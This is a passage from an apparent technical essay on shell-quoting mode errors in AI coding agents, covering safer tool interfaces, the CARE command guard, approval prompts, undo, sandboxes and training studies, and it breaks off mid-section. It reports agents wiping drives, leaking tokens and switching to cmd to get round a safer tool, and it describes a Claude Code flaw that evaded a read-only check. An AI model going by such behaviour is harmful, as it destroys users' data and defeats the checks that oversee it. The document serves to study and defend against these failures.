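The harness runs `git commit -F -`, which makes Git read the commit message from standard input. The agent doesn't need to escape characters with backslashes, because neither JSON nor a shell parses its text.

### Which parser goes and which stays

| Method | Parser that no longer handles the text | What still does |
|---|---|---|
| File or standard input (`git commit -F`, `gh --body-file`) | Shell | JSON in the file-writing tool; the receiving program |
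| Argument list without a shell | Shell | JSON; the program's own parser for options |
| Escaping by the harness | None, but the escapes cancel the added parser's effect | JSON; the shell that runs the command |
| Temporary script | Any outer shell around the command | JSON; the shell that runs the script |
| File-editing tool | Shell | JSON; the tool's search for the place to edit |
| Free-form tool input | JSON | Whatever program receives the text |
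| Output constrained by a grammar | None | All of them |

If the agent had used `--body-file` to post the GitHub comment about the `date` field, only GitHub's Markdown parser would have treated the backticks as special, as the agent intended. This protection fails if the agent creates the file using a heredoc with an unquoted marker, because Bash then expands the text before writing it to the file.

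Argument lists leave one problem that is unrelated to quoting. Each program determines which of its arguments are options, so a file called `-rf` can still change what `rm` does. Many programs accept a double hyphen as a sign that only file names follow. On Windows, starting a batch file still invokes cmd, even with an argument list, because cmd runs batch files.

The harness can do the escaping itself or save the command as a script. Li and colleagues found that either method undid all the damage from their added shell. Neither method fixes a command that is already wrong. For example, if the agent puts unescaped backticks inside double quotes, the shell will still run the text between them when it runs the script.

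OpenAI has offered free-form tool inputs since it released GPT-5 in August 2025. They suit code and patches, which are full of quotation marks and line breaks that the model would have to escape in JSON. But backticks are as dangerous as before if the input goes to Bash.

Unlike the other methods, a grammar restricts the model's output rather than the path. Before the model produces each token, the software rules out every token that would break the format. This guarantees valid JSON but not the right content. In the earlier example of C code in a JSON field, the model wrote the quotation mark before `model.bin` without a backslash, and the parser rejected the whole call. A grammar would have treated that quotation mark as the end of the string and allowed only a comma or a closing brace after it. The harness would then have received valid JSON containing half a command, with no parser error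 to show that anything was wrong.

### A forcing function for deletion

The Windows deletions suggest a tool that does nothing but delete one folder:

```
delete_folder  {"path": "D:\\temp"}
```

The harness should delete the folder through the operating system's file functions, not by building an `rmdir` command from the path. A shell running that command could split the path at a quotation mark and leave a lone backslash as the target, which is the fault the tool is supposed to remove.

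The agent still writes JSON, so it has to double each backslash. If it forgets, the JSON parser reads the `\t` in `\temp` as a tab, and the tool looks for a folder whose name is a tab followed by "emp". No such folder exists, so the tool returns an error. Many other paths, such as `D:\work`, aren't valid JSON without the doubled backslash. This is close to Norman's third option, in which input meant for another mode does no harm.

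A developer can add a lockout, a forcing function that keeps people or programs out of a dangerous area. Here the tool would accept only paths inside the project folder, so it could not delete a drive however the request was worded.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published on 19 December 2024, recommends this approach, which it calls poka-yoke, Japanese for "mistake-proofing". It advises developers to change a tool's arguments so that errors are harder to make. While building a coding agent, Anthropic's engineers found that the model made mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved out of the project's main folder. A relative path such as `src/main.py` refers to different files depending on the current folder, so that folder was in effect a mode. The engineers changed the tool to require absolute paths and report, without giving figures, that the model then used it "flawlessly".

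Absolute paths remove only that one mode. The June command that emptied a C: drive contained the folder's absolute path, but the stray backslash in front of it caused the deletion.

Anthropic also advises developers to keep formats close to text found naturally on the internet and to avoid making the model escape strings. This advice can conflict with mistake-proofing, because the safest interface for a task may be one that no model was trained on.

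### Editing code by name

A common kind of file-editing tool takes the old text and the new text from the model, finds the old text in the file and replaces it. No shell parses the code, so dollar signs and backticks are safe. But the edit fails if the old text differs from the file by even one space.

*CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents refer to code by name instead. It parses each file into a syntax tree, which represents the program's functions, classes and other parts. One tool, `readCode`, returns the complete function an agent names. The other, `editCode`, takes a name, an operation (insert, replace or remove) and any new code. It adjusts the indentation, parses the result and doesn't save the file if it has a syntax error. An agent can therefore delete a 44-line function by name, without reproducing its code.

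Kim and colleagues tested six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. They kept the prompts the same and changed only the tools.

| Model | Solved with text tools (%) | Solved with CODESTRUCT (%) | Edit errors per task, text tools | Edit errors per task, CODESTRUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4 | 62.0 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
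| GPT-5-nano | 19.6 | 40.4 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 61.2 | 66.2 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8 | 16.0 | 13.01 | 10.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 13.0 | 14.25 | 11.97 |

The three strongest models made 76 to 88 per cent fewer edit errors. GPT-5's solve rate changed by only 1.2 points, or six tasks, which could be chance. A strong model usually detects a failed edit and tries again, so the errors had mostly wasted time and tokens. GPT-5's total cost fell by 19.5 per cent.

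GPT-5-nano solved twice as many problems with CODESTRUCT as with text tools, even though it made more edit errors. It ended only 36 of the 500 tasks without changing the code, compared with 233 when it used text tools. It attempted more edits, and more of them failed.

Safer editing doesn't account for all of the gains. GPT-5-mini's score fell by 1.4 points when Kim and colleagues removed `editCode` and by 5.2 points when they removed `readCode` instead, so finding code by name helped more than changing it by name. The cause of the text-editing errors is also uncertain. The paper attributes them mainly to old text that was missing from the file or occurred more than once, but also reports that neither error message appears in the logs.

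CODESTRUCT doesn't necessarily remove the shell either. The paper's worked example shows the calls as command lines, with the new code between single quotes:

```
editCode compiler.py replace_node SQLDeleteCompiler.as_sql --replacement 'def as_sql(self): ...'
```

If a shell parsed this line, an apostrophe in the new code would end the argument early. The software can also receive calls through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, and those calls put the code in a separate field.

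Amazon reports a similar result for its coding tool Kiro, which needed 27 model calls per task instead of 41 when it used its own editor based on syntax trees. Kim and colleagues also work at Amazon, so the two results are not independent.

### Flags and JSON on the command line

Some developers recommend that command-line programs for agents accept one block of JSON instead of many flags (named options such as `--region`). Poehnelt argues for raw JSON in *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents*. The idea is plausible because JSON can show clearly which settings belong together.

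Microsoft's *Don't rewrite your CLI for agents* (2026) tested the idea in July with an invented program called `podctl`. The task was to set up two connected services with more than 30 settings. One version accepted only flags, and the other accepted only JSON on the command line. Both checked the settings with the same code. Five models attempted the task five times with each version, using PowerShell on Windows.

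| Model | Correct with flags | Correct with JSON | Cost with flags | Cost with JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | $0.08 | $0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | $0.05 | $0.47 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | $0.05 | $0.54 |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | $0.01 | $0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | $0.03 | $0.23 |

In all three of its failures, Haiku wrote correct JSON but could not get it through PowerShell. It tried encoding the text, piping it from a file and passing it through cmd, the step that preceded many of the drive deletions. The stronger models ran into the same quoting errors but recovered, at 4 to 11 times the cost of using flags.

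Microsoft then repeated the test with Sonnet 4.6 in Bash on a Mac. JSON cost 1.5 times as much as flags there, compared with nine times as much in PowerShell. The payload and the model were the same, so most of the extra cost in PowerShell probably came from its quoting rules rather than from JSON itself.

Five runs of one task are too few to estimate failure rates precisely. The settings were also easy to pass as flags because they were names, numbers and addresses with hardly any special characters. Flags don't protect prose. In `git commit -m`, `-m` is a flag, but the shell can still run text inside backticks in the message that follows. Microsoft did not test a version of the program that reads its JSON from a file, which would have kept the clear structure and avoided the shell's quoting rules.

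### The price of a safer interface

Shells are popular because they combine programs freely. An argument list has no pipes, loops or patterns for file names, and an agent that uses shell syntax in one makes the opposite mode error, because the program receives that syntax as literal text. Suppose an agent passes `-p` and `~/backup` to `mkdir` in an argument list. The `-p` option creates any missing parent folders, so `mkdir` makes a folder literally called `~` inside the current folder and puts `backup` in it. The folder itself is harmless, but if someone tries to remove it by running `rm -rf ~` in a shell, the shell replaces `~` with the path of the home directory, and `rm` deletes that instead.

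Adding a safe tool next to a shell gives the agent one more mode to keep track of. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) raises the same question of whether to give an agent one general tool, such as Bash, or several specialised ones. A specialised tool also works as a forcing function only if the agent cannot bypass it. In several of the Cursor cases, the agent switched to cmd because a safer attempt had failed. Drivers reacted similarly to seatbelt interlocks, which stopped a car from starting until the belt was fastened and which imaginari.es, a collection of design patterns, describes as historically very unpopular. A developer who wants the protection must also block deletion through the shell, for example with a sandbox.

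Unfamiliar formats cause errors of their own. CODESTRUCT's remaining edit errors were mostly malformed operations and names that did not match anything in the file, and GPT-5-nano made more errors with it than with text. Mixing old and new tools can be worse than using either alone. Qwen3-32B solved 14.8 per cent of the problems with text tools alone, but only 8.2 per cent with `editCode` and without `readCode`. Kim and colleagues think the prompts and the model's plans still relied on looking up code by name.

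Errors can also move into the fields of a tool call, as when models in the small QuoteBench pilot copied markers into the content field. A structured interface can ensure that a field arrives unchanged, but someone still has to check that its contents are correct.

### Why the remedy works for any model

The pedal reduced mode errors because holding it down let people feel which mode they were in. A language model has no muscles, so there is little reason to expect a quasimode to help it in the same way. The advice to remove the second meaning applies much better to agents, because it changes how the text is parsed. A backtick in a file that Git reads cannot start a command, whether the agent put it there out of habit, from a false belief about Bash or by chance.

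QuoteBench supports this directly. Li and colleagues repaired the harness after the models had written their commands, so the recovery can't have come from a change in the models. The recovery was as complete for the weak models as for the strong ones.

The protection covers only errors about how a parser will interpret text. If an agent picks the wrong folder, a deletion tool that doesn't use a shell will still delete that folder, unless it is outside the area the tool accepts.

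## Signals, checks and undo

Some agents need pipes, loops or a remote server, so their developers have to keep the shell, where text can mean something different than it does in prose. Developers can still make the current mode more obvious or inspect commands before they run, and they can limit the damage when both measures fail.

### Tones, a pink screen and a pedal

Monk (1986) suspected that mode indicators on a display often fail because people are looking elsewhere, such as at the keyboard or a document they are copying. Brewster's thesis on sound in computer interfaces describes how Monk tested sound as an alternative. Subjects played a game in which they ran a chemical plant with five reactors and lost if any reactor ran out of oxygen. To add oxygen, they typed the reactor's five-digit number in one mode, then switched to another mode and typed the amount. Typing either number in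 the wrong mode was a mode error.

Every keystroke made a sound. One group heard a high tone (2,200 hertz) when entering reactor numbers and a low tone (250 hertz) when entering amounts. The control group heard the same sound in both modes. The group with two tones made a third fewer mode errors. This is slightly surprising, because each tone came only after a keypress and would seem more likely to speed up recovery than to prevent errors. Monk thought the tones made players more aware of the modes in general.

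The pedal experiment by Sellen and colleagues also tested a visual signal. In half of the rounds, the whole screen turned dark pink while the editor was in insert mode. All 24 subjects used both the keyboard and the pedal, with and without the pink screen. The pink screen significantly reduced mode errors, but it accounted for only 4 to 5 per cent of the variation in them, about a third as much as the pedal. Unlike the pedal, it did not measurably change how quickly people finished or how long they took to resume after an interruption. The pink screen helped experts when they used the keyboard but gave them no added benefit when they used the pedal.

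The pedal may have worked better because the pink screen competed with the text for visual attention and could be ignored, or because the pedal left the fingers free for typing. A second experiment tested whether using a foot was enough to explain the advantage. Fifteen experienced vi users did the same task with the keyboard, the original pedal and a latching pedal. They held the original pedal down while inserting text, as with Shift, and pressed the latching pedal once to start and again to stop, as with caps lock.

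The held pedal produced significantly fewer mode errors than either alternative, and people finished faster with it. The latching pedal was no better than the keyboard unless the researchers counted unnecessary presses of Escape as errors. Moving the job to the foot was therefore not what helped. People had to keep the mode in force themselves, and the effort reminded them of it. (The experiment doesn't show whether the effort or the sensation matters more. Sellen and colleagues suggested testing this by applying pressure to a person's arm in one of the modes.)

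Experts often pressed Escape just to be sure they were out of insert mode. This is safe because a second Escape changes nothing, but an extra press of the latching pedal would have switched to the wrong mode. The mode button at Strasbourg seems to have had the same drawback.

### What can serve as a signal to a model

An agent can copy the Escape habit by beginning a command with `cd /home/ana/project &&`. The rest of the command then runs in that folder wherever the shell was before, so the agent doesn't need to remember the earlier state. If the folder is missing, the rest of the command doesn't run.

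Copying the tones or the pedal is harder. A developer can tell a model about its current mode in at least four places:

| Signal | When the model receives it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the prompt | Before the first command | May be far from the command it concerns, or out of date |
| Tool description | With the list of tools | Covers every command alike, including those that start another shell |
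| Shell's name beside the command | Just before it writes the command | Usually names only the first parser |
| Output after execution | Once the command has finished | Too late for that command, and often looks normal after a silent failure |

The best evidence is for the sentence in the prompt, which helped most of the models in QuoteBench. OpenAI put its Windows deletion rules in the tool descriptions of Codex, but no published test seems to compare the four places.

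The output an agent receives after running a command resembles Monk's tones, since both follow an action. But a wrong digit in Monk's game did little harm before the tone sounded, while an agent's whole command has run by the time any output arrives. The output can also be falsely reassuring. SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024, displayed "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output" after commands that printed nothing. This message was helpful after a correct command, but it could also appear after a command that had written damaged text to a file.

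The closest equivalent to the held pedal might be a field that the model has to fill in for every command:

```
{"shell": "powershell", "command": "Remove-Item -LiteralPath 'D:\\temp' -Recurse"}
```

The harness would start whichever shell the field names, so the label would always be current. The model would also write the shell's name just before the command, where it is most likely to influence the quoting. Setting the shell once at the start of a session would be more like the latching pedal.

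The comparison fails here because a model can write "powershell" and then escape quotation marks as if for Bash. In the June deletion, the agent's command began with `cmd` but still used backslashes that cmd does not treat as escapes. Tones and pedals also help people by using senses that the task leaves free, whereas a model receives the signal as text, along with everything else. Capitalizing or repeating a warning only changes that text and does not create a separate channel that is harder to ignore.

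A signal's usefulness also depends on how accurately and completely it describes the path a command takes. The word "powershell" is accurate but incomplete if the command then passes through cmd. QuoteBench showed that describing a parser the harness has already neutralised makes results worse.

### Syntax checks

A check before execution doesn't rely on the model to detect the mistake. The simplest is Bash's `-n` option, which parses a command without running it. It finds errors such as an unclosed quotation mark, but it accepts the commit message with `parse_date` in backticks because command substitution is valid syntax. ShellCheck also looks for other likely faults, but its usual suggestion is to replace backticks with `$( )`, which would damage this commit message just as much.

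Checks of edited files have worked better. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave their agent a command that replaced a range of lines in an open file. After each edit, a linter (a program that checks code for errors) ran on the result. If the edit had introduced a serious error, the editor discarded it and showed the agent the error, the code before and after the edit, and a prompt to try again. After a valid edit, the editor automatically showed the agent the updated lines.

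With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0 per cent of 300 software problems, compared with 10.3 per cent without the editing command. The difference reflects the whole editor, not just the linter. Both scores are very low by current standards, so the design is now of more interest than the numbers. A linter of this kind would reject a Python file with a code fence around it, but it would accept a valid line that deletes the wrong records. It also doesn't guard against harmful shell commands, because the editor can't discard their effects.

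### CARE's check on shell commands

*CARE* goes further than a syntax check by estimating how dangerous a command is. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a program that sits between the agent and a Linux shell and examines each command in three stages:

1. It rewrites the command in a standard form without running any of it. For instance, it removes an outer `bash -c` and decodes text that someone has disguised.
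2. It gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. They cover the command's structure, the kind of action, the files it would touch and its resemblance to 139 known dangerous patterns. For the files, it expands the home folder, follows links to their real location, and treats writing as riskier than reading.
3. It combines the scores and allows the command, blocks it or marks it as doubtful. A language model judges doubtful commands, unless strong evidence such as a write to a protected path already justifies blocking them.

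The combined score is a weighted sum:

```
score = 0.3 action + 0.3 path + 0.3 pattern + 0.1 structure

below 0.15        allow
0.15 up to 0.35   doubtful
0.35 or more      block
```

One test command would have made the shell start a hidden program every time the shell closed. The action score was 0.60 and the others were zero, so the total was 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18. That made the command doubtful, and the language model blocked it.

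CARE detected 75.9 per cent of the 220 dangerous commands in a test set of 549, and wrongly blocked 0.9 per cent of the safe ones. It took 2.3 milliseconds on average. An agent solved 57.0 per cent of 300 ordinary shell tasks with CARE and 57.3 per cent without it, so the protection barely affected task success. The path score improved detection considerably. Without it, the version that doesn't use a language model detected only 52.7 per cent of the dangerous commands.

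Other commands were harder to judge. In three further tests, CARE wrongly blocked 8 to 13 per cent of harmless samples, some of them chosen because they looked dangerous. Liu and colleagues also ran 600 attack commands written by a Qwen model in a sandbox. Without a guard, 74.8 per cent succeeded. CARE reduced this to 52.5 per cent, but the version without the language model judge reduced it further, to 37.3 per cent. The judge was the same model that had written the attacks, and it let through commands that the fixed rules had marked as doubtful.

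CARE checks each command separately, so it can miss an attack that downloads a file in one step and runs it in another. For mode errors, it matters more that CARE has no access to the user's request or the conversation. Its dangerous test commands simulate attacks, which often involve unusual programs or sensitive files. But an agent that accidentally deletes the wrong project folder uses an ordinary command on an ordinary path, and the mistake is only detectable by comparing the command with the request.

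### Showing the expanded target

Take a command that deletes everything in a build folder:

```
rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR/"*
```

The syntax is valid, and the command works as intended if `BUILD_DIR` holds the name of a folder. If the variable is unset, Bash expands the last part to `/bin`, `/boot` and every other folder at the root of the drive. ShellCheck warns about this pattern, but it cannot determine whether the variable will have a value when the command runs.

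A check should therefore examine the targets after expansion. The June deletion on Windows, with a simpler path, would look like this:

```
As written:   cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\work\old\""
Will delete:  C:\
              C:\work\old\
```

A person reading only the first line could easily approve the command. The second line makes the error obvious, and a program could block the command automatically because `C:\` is outside the project.

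Producing that second line is the difficult part, because the checker has to apply PowerShell's rules and then cmd's. If it applied Bash's rules, it would list only the intended folder and make the command look safe. A checker is in effect a second parser, and it can parse the command differently from the shell that runs it. Liu and colleagues cite a security flaw of this kind in Claude Code, CVE-2025-66032, in which attackers could use abbreviated options and the variable `$IFS` to get around a check for commands that only read files. `$IFS` normally holds a space, a tab and a line break, so text that a simple check treats as one word can become several in the shell.

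A harness could use the real shell to expand a command before running it. Putting `printf '%s\n'` in front of a simple Bash command prints its expanded words instead of running it. But if the command contains backticks, Bash runs the text between them to get the words to print, so the check itself could delete files. It is safer for the harness to stop at any active substitution and report it without expanding it.

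The target can also change between the check and the command, for example if another program replaces a folder with a link. A separate check followed by a shell command is much more vulnerable to this than a deletion tool that looks up the real location once, checks it and deletes that same location.

### Approval prompts and habit

Cursor's staff advised users to approve destructive commands by hand. This works only if people read what they approve. Raskin argued in *The Humane Interface* that they soon stop reading, because a confirmation that almost always gets the same answer becomes part of the action. Someone who deletes files by pressing a key and then clicking "Yes" will eventually click without making a separate decision. The experts who pressed Escape after every interruption had formed a similar but harmless habit.

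Brewster notes that listeners get used to a constant sound and notice it again only when it changes. Users can similarly stop noticing an approval prompt that looks the same for a folder listing and a deletion.

The test results for CARE give an idea of how often a person would have to answer. Suppose that one command in a hundred is dangerous, as Liu and colleagues do in an illustration, and that the harness asks for approval whenever a guard raises an alarm. Applying each guard's rates from the main test to 10,000 commands gives:

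| Rule for asking | Dangerous commands shown | Harmless commands shown | Dangerous commands missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every command | 100 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian, a general safety model from IBM | 82 | 4,544 | 18 |
| A Qwen model that judges each command | 67 | 1,114 | 33 |
| CARE | 76 | 90 | 24 |

With Granite Guardian, a person would see about 55 harmless commands for each dangerous one. With CARE, nearly half of the prompts would involve a dangerous command, so they would be worth reading. But if CARE wrongly blocked commands at the higher rates found in the other tests, it would show the person roughly 800 to 1,300 harmless ones. A person asked about every command would catch all the dangerous ones only if their attention never lapsed.

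One complaint about Claude Code concerns repeated requests to approve commands that contain command substitution. There is a good reason to ask, since the text that a substitution inserts is unknown until it runs. But the rule covers far too much. Published copies of Claude Code's system prompt from 2025 tell the model to write commit messages like this:

```
git commit -m "$(cat <<'EOF'
Fix crash in `parse_date`
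EOF
)"
```

The quoted marker makes this safe, but the command still contains a substitution, so a rule that matches only `$(` would interrupt it every time. The user would learn to approve such commands, and would then probably approve one with an accidental substitution.

A better prompt would appear less often and be more specific. The harness could let the harmless form above pass without a prompt, but ask for approval before a deletion outside the project or a substitution in text meant for publication. The prompt should show the expanded target and perhaps the number of files, because users are less likely to approve "Delete 210,000 files from D:\?" by reflex than another request to run `cmd`.

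### What undo can restore

The experts in the first pedal experiment made somewhat more mode errors than the novices, although the difference could be due to chance. Sellen and colleagues suggested that experts could be less careful because they corrected their errors quickly. Undo gives an agent's user some of the same freedom. Raskin preferred undo to confirmation because it does not depend on anyone predicting the error.

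Undo has to cover the shell, however, and many tools track only changes made through the agent's own file editor, as Cursor's record of deleted files did. The usual methods also differ in what they save:

| Method | Can restore | Cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Git | Files as they were at the last commit | Uncommitted work, and files that Git ignores, such as local passwords |
| Recycle bin | Files that a program moved there | Files deleted with `rm` or `rmdir`, which bypass it |
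| Snapshot of the drive | Everything on the drive at that moment | Work done since then, and changes on other computers |
| Backup on another machine | Files even after the loss of a whole drive | Work done since the last backup |
| Disposable copy for the agent | The original files, which the agent never touched | Anything the agent sent over the network |

A harness can provide a deletion tool that moves files to the recycle bin, but the agent can still bypass it by deleting files with a shell command. File system snapshots avoid this problem because they can restore files no matter which program deleted them. They are most useful if the harness takes one just before each risky command, since restoring yesterday's snapshot would also discard today's good work.

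A sandbox limits the damage in advance. If the operating system lets the agent write only inside the project folder, a command to delete `C:\` fails everywhere outside that folder, however it is quoted. The project itself is still exposed, because the agent needs to change it. A disposable copy protects the project. The agent works on the copy, and a person or a test decides which changes to bring back. Even `rm -rf ~` then destroys only the copy, provided the real home folder is not connected to it. Liu and colleagues also say that CARE does not replace a sandbox.

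None of these methods can retrieve information that has left the machine, such as the tokens in the OpenClaw incident. A sandbox that let the agent reach GitHub would also have let it publish the tokens there, and restoring the computer from a snapshot would leave them public. Cancelling the tokens prevents further use but does not reverse what anyone has already done with them. Emails, payments and deletions on a remote server pose the same problem.

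Undo also depends on someone noticing the error. An empty drive is obvious, but a commit message with a missing word may go unnoticed until the snapshots taken before it are gone, and by then other people may have copied the commit.

A delay can take the place of undo for messages that leave the machine. The harness could hold the text for a minute and compare it with what the agent meant to send. This check would have to come after the shell had processed the text. It would have exposed the OpenClaw leak before the text reached GitHub.

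## Training people and training models against mode errors

Safer interfaces, checks and undo limit the harm from an agent's habits, while training is meant to change the habits themselves. Psychologists have studied for decades how well training does this in people.

### Learning from errors

Practice alone is a poor remedy for slips, because slips occur when a skilled person acts automatically. In the vi experiment, the experts made no fewer mode errors than the novices.

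In error management training, learners get only basic information about a new program, then work on difficult tasks without step-by-step instructions, so they are almost certain to make errors. The trainer tells them to expect errors and repeats slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!", but gives no help when something goes wrong.

Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (2008), combined 24 studies, with 2,183 participants in total, that each compared error management training with another kind of training. The overall effect was 0.44 standard deviations, which means that the average learner given error management training did better than about two thirds of the comparison group.

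| Comparison | Advantage of error management training |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.44 |
| Performance during training | Not significant |
| Performance after training | 0.56 |
| New tasks similar to those in training | 0.20 |
| New tasks that needed a different solution | 0.80 |
| Against free exploration without encouragement | 0.19 |

The last row suggests that exploration works better with encouragement. Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues tested this with 87 participants in *Integrating Errors into the Training Process*. People who explored a program with encouragement did better than both those who explored without it and those who followed instructions.

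Individual studies disagreed widely. Some early ones found an advantage of about 1, but one on searching electronic databases found a disadvantage of about 0.75. A database returns results even for a poor search, so learners could not easily tell when they had made an error. Across all the studies, the method helped significantly only when the task gave clear feedback, although the difference in benefit between tasks with clear and unclear feedback could be due to chance. An agent gets the same kind of unclear feedback when a failure is silent.

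Most of these studies measured how well people completed tasks, not how often they made mode errors. The participants were also still learning, so the results are better evidence about mistakes and recovery than about experts' slips.

### Pilots and autopilot modes

Pilots have more at stake, and airlines train them extensively, but mode errors still occurred in full-mission simulations of the A320, the aircraft in the Strasbourg accident. In another set of simulated scenarios, pilots' performance was related to how they understood the automation, but not to their flight experience, their experience with automation or the source of their automation training.

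That result is a correlation, but evidence from a computer-based tutor for vertical navigation supports it. The tutor helped pilots moving to highly automated aircraft understand and use the system better. Teaching how the modes work may therefore help more than additional flying hours, especially when errors come from a false belief.

Boeing's Mode Awareness Program addressed design as well as training. In *What's it doing now?*, a talk about the program, Mumaw (2000) listed four areas for recommendations. Two covered training, in knowledge of the flight management system and in monitoring it. The other two covered the design of the crew's interface and of the system's functions.

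### Where formatting habits come from

A model's habits begin in pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge amount of text. Much of that text comes from sites such as GitHub and Stack Exchange, where people write in Markdown. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ten essays each. The base version, which had only been pretrained, produced 28 Markdown features such as headings and bold text, while the version with further training produced five. Pretraining alone can therefore create the habit, and later training can weaken it, although ten essays from one small model are limited evidence.

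Freeburg also asked 12 finished models for essays, with and without an instruction to avoid Markdown. With the instruction, 11 of them used no headings, lists or bold text. But GPT-4.1 still used 9.10 long dashes per 1,000 words, down only slightly from 10.62 without the instruction. Freeburg attributes this to the dash also being ordinary punctuation, which an instruction about formatting does not cover. Backticks are similar, since they are valid in both Markdown and Bash, but Freeburg did not count them.

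Preference training comes later. People or models choose the better of two answers, and the model learns to write answers like the chosen ones. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare answers from anonymous models. They measured how the odds of winning changed when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival:

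| Feature | Higher odds of winning (%) |
|---|---|
| Bold text | 19.0 |
| Headings | 9.1 |
| Lists | 6.6 |
| Emoji | 3.5 |
| Code blocks | 0.8 (could be chance) |

Bold text would raise an even chance of winning to about 54 per cent. The advantage fell to 11.0 per cent once Zilinskas and colleagues also accounted for length and language. These are associations, and a heavily formatted answer may also be better organised. Code blocks had the weakest link with winning, so the votes are little evidence that users reward backticks in particular.

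A small bias in the data can have a large effect on a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. In a test reported in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), 0.7 per cent of the training pairs falsely labelled a bold answer as better than the same answer without bold, and another 1.4 per cent did the same for lists. The reward model then preferred bold answers 89.0 per cent of the time and lists 92.5 per cent. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns that reward models may favour lists where prose would be more suitable.

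Whether this bias reaches the finished model depends on the training. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reinforcement learning against a reward model built from English preferences substantially increased Llama-3.3-70B's use of headings, bold text and lists. (The researchers left code blocks out of part of the count, because the sign for a Markdown heading has other meanings in code.)

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, found almost no increase in Markdown use. Their annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as they favoured longer answers. Training directly on these choices made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer, but the share containing Markdown rose only from 58.3 to 61.8 per cent, within the margin of error. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. One possible reason is that both models had already picked up the formatting, since Ferrara and colleagues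 had trained them on the winning answers before this comparison began.

These studies help explain why chat replies contain so much formatting. But none examined tool calls, and nobody seems to have traced a misplaced backtick in a command to either stage of training.

### BashCoder-R1 and its reward

A developer can also reward good commands directly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BashCoder-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Bash in three stages:

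1. The model continued pretraining on 676,524 Bash scripts, without their comments, and 300,000 samples of other text and code.
2. It learned from 12,334 examples that paired a request with written reasoning and a correct command or script. Another model drafted the reasoning, and six experienced system administrators reviewed and corrected it.
3. It practised on the 1,824 hardest examples through reinforcement learning. For each request, the model wrote eight answers, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

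The reward had three parts, each scored 0 or 1:

```
reward = 0.3 syntax + 0.5 robustness + 0.2 format
```

In the reward, syntax meant passing Bash's `-n` check, format meant giving at least three steps of reasoning before the answer, and robustness meant that ShellCheck reported nothing. Calculating the reward never involved running the answer, but Yu and colleagues did run multi-line scripts when preparing the examples, and they ran everything in the final test.

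Consider what this reward would do with the earlier commit message. All three of these commands have valid syntax:

```
git commit -m "Fix crash in $(parse_date) when input is empty"
git commit -m 'Fix crash in `parse_date` when input is empty'
git commit -m "Fix crash in \`parse_date\` when input is empty"
```

The first command loses the function's name, while the other two are correct. ShellCheck flags only the second, because the shell doesn't run backticks inside single quotes and the writer may have wanted it to. With suitable reasoning, the damaged message would therefore score 1.0 and the simplest correct one 0.5. ShellCheck can't determine whether the writer meant the backticks as formatting, so a reward based on its output can't account for that intent.

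Yu and colleagues tested the model on 773 single-line commands and 179 scripts. The table shows the percentage that passed each check for this model and for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same family and size.

| Check | Qwen, commands | BashCoder-R1, commands | Qwen, scripts | BashCoder-R1, scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | 94.57 | 100.00 | 94.97 | 94.97 |
| Valid, with no ShellCheck findings | 45.67 | 95.99 | 12.29 | 79.33 |
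| Functional tests | 92.88 | 93.01 | 91.06 | 93.85 |
| All of these | 42.95 | 90.04 | 11.17 | 73.18 |

The training rewarded answers free of ShellCheck findings, and far more answers were free of them afterward. The functional results improved by only one task among the single-line commands and five among the scripts.

The functional tests left little room for improvement, though. Every model failed the same 54 single-line tasks because of how the tests were written, so the highest possible score was 93.01 per cent. Some tests also seem too lenient. Llama-3.2-1B passed the functional tests on 89.91 per cent of the commands but the syntax check on only 84.22 per cent, so at least 44 commands with invalid syntax counted as working. The study is good evidence that training can change a model's Bash style, but it can't show whether the new style prevents many failures.

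The stages also depended on each other. Without the examples and the extra pretraining, only 43.21 per cent of single-line commands were free of findings after reinforcement learning, slightly fewer than with the ordinary Qwen model.

### Rewards from commands that run

Other projects reward the result of running commands. *Endless Terminals* (2026) describes a typical set-up. The model writes a command, a persistent shell runs it, and the harness returns the output and whether the command succeeded. This repeats until the model declares the task complete.

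A silent failure looks like success here too, so the final check has to detect the error. A test that checks only whether a commit exists would reward a commit message with a missing word. QuoteBench's checker would reject that message because it compares every byte.

Training of this kind improves general skill in the terminal. In *SETA* (2026), Qwen3-8B's best result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of varied terminal tasks, rose from 3.6 to 12 per cent. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained only 3 points, with an uncertainty of 2.5. *T1* (2026) reports that a first attempt with a much larger model, rewarded only on whether it passed the whole task, never beat the version trained on examples. A single pass or fail gives little information about which command in a long session went wrong, so the researchers switched to a more detailed reward.

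### Training on recovery

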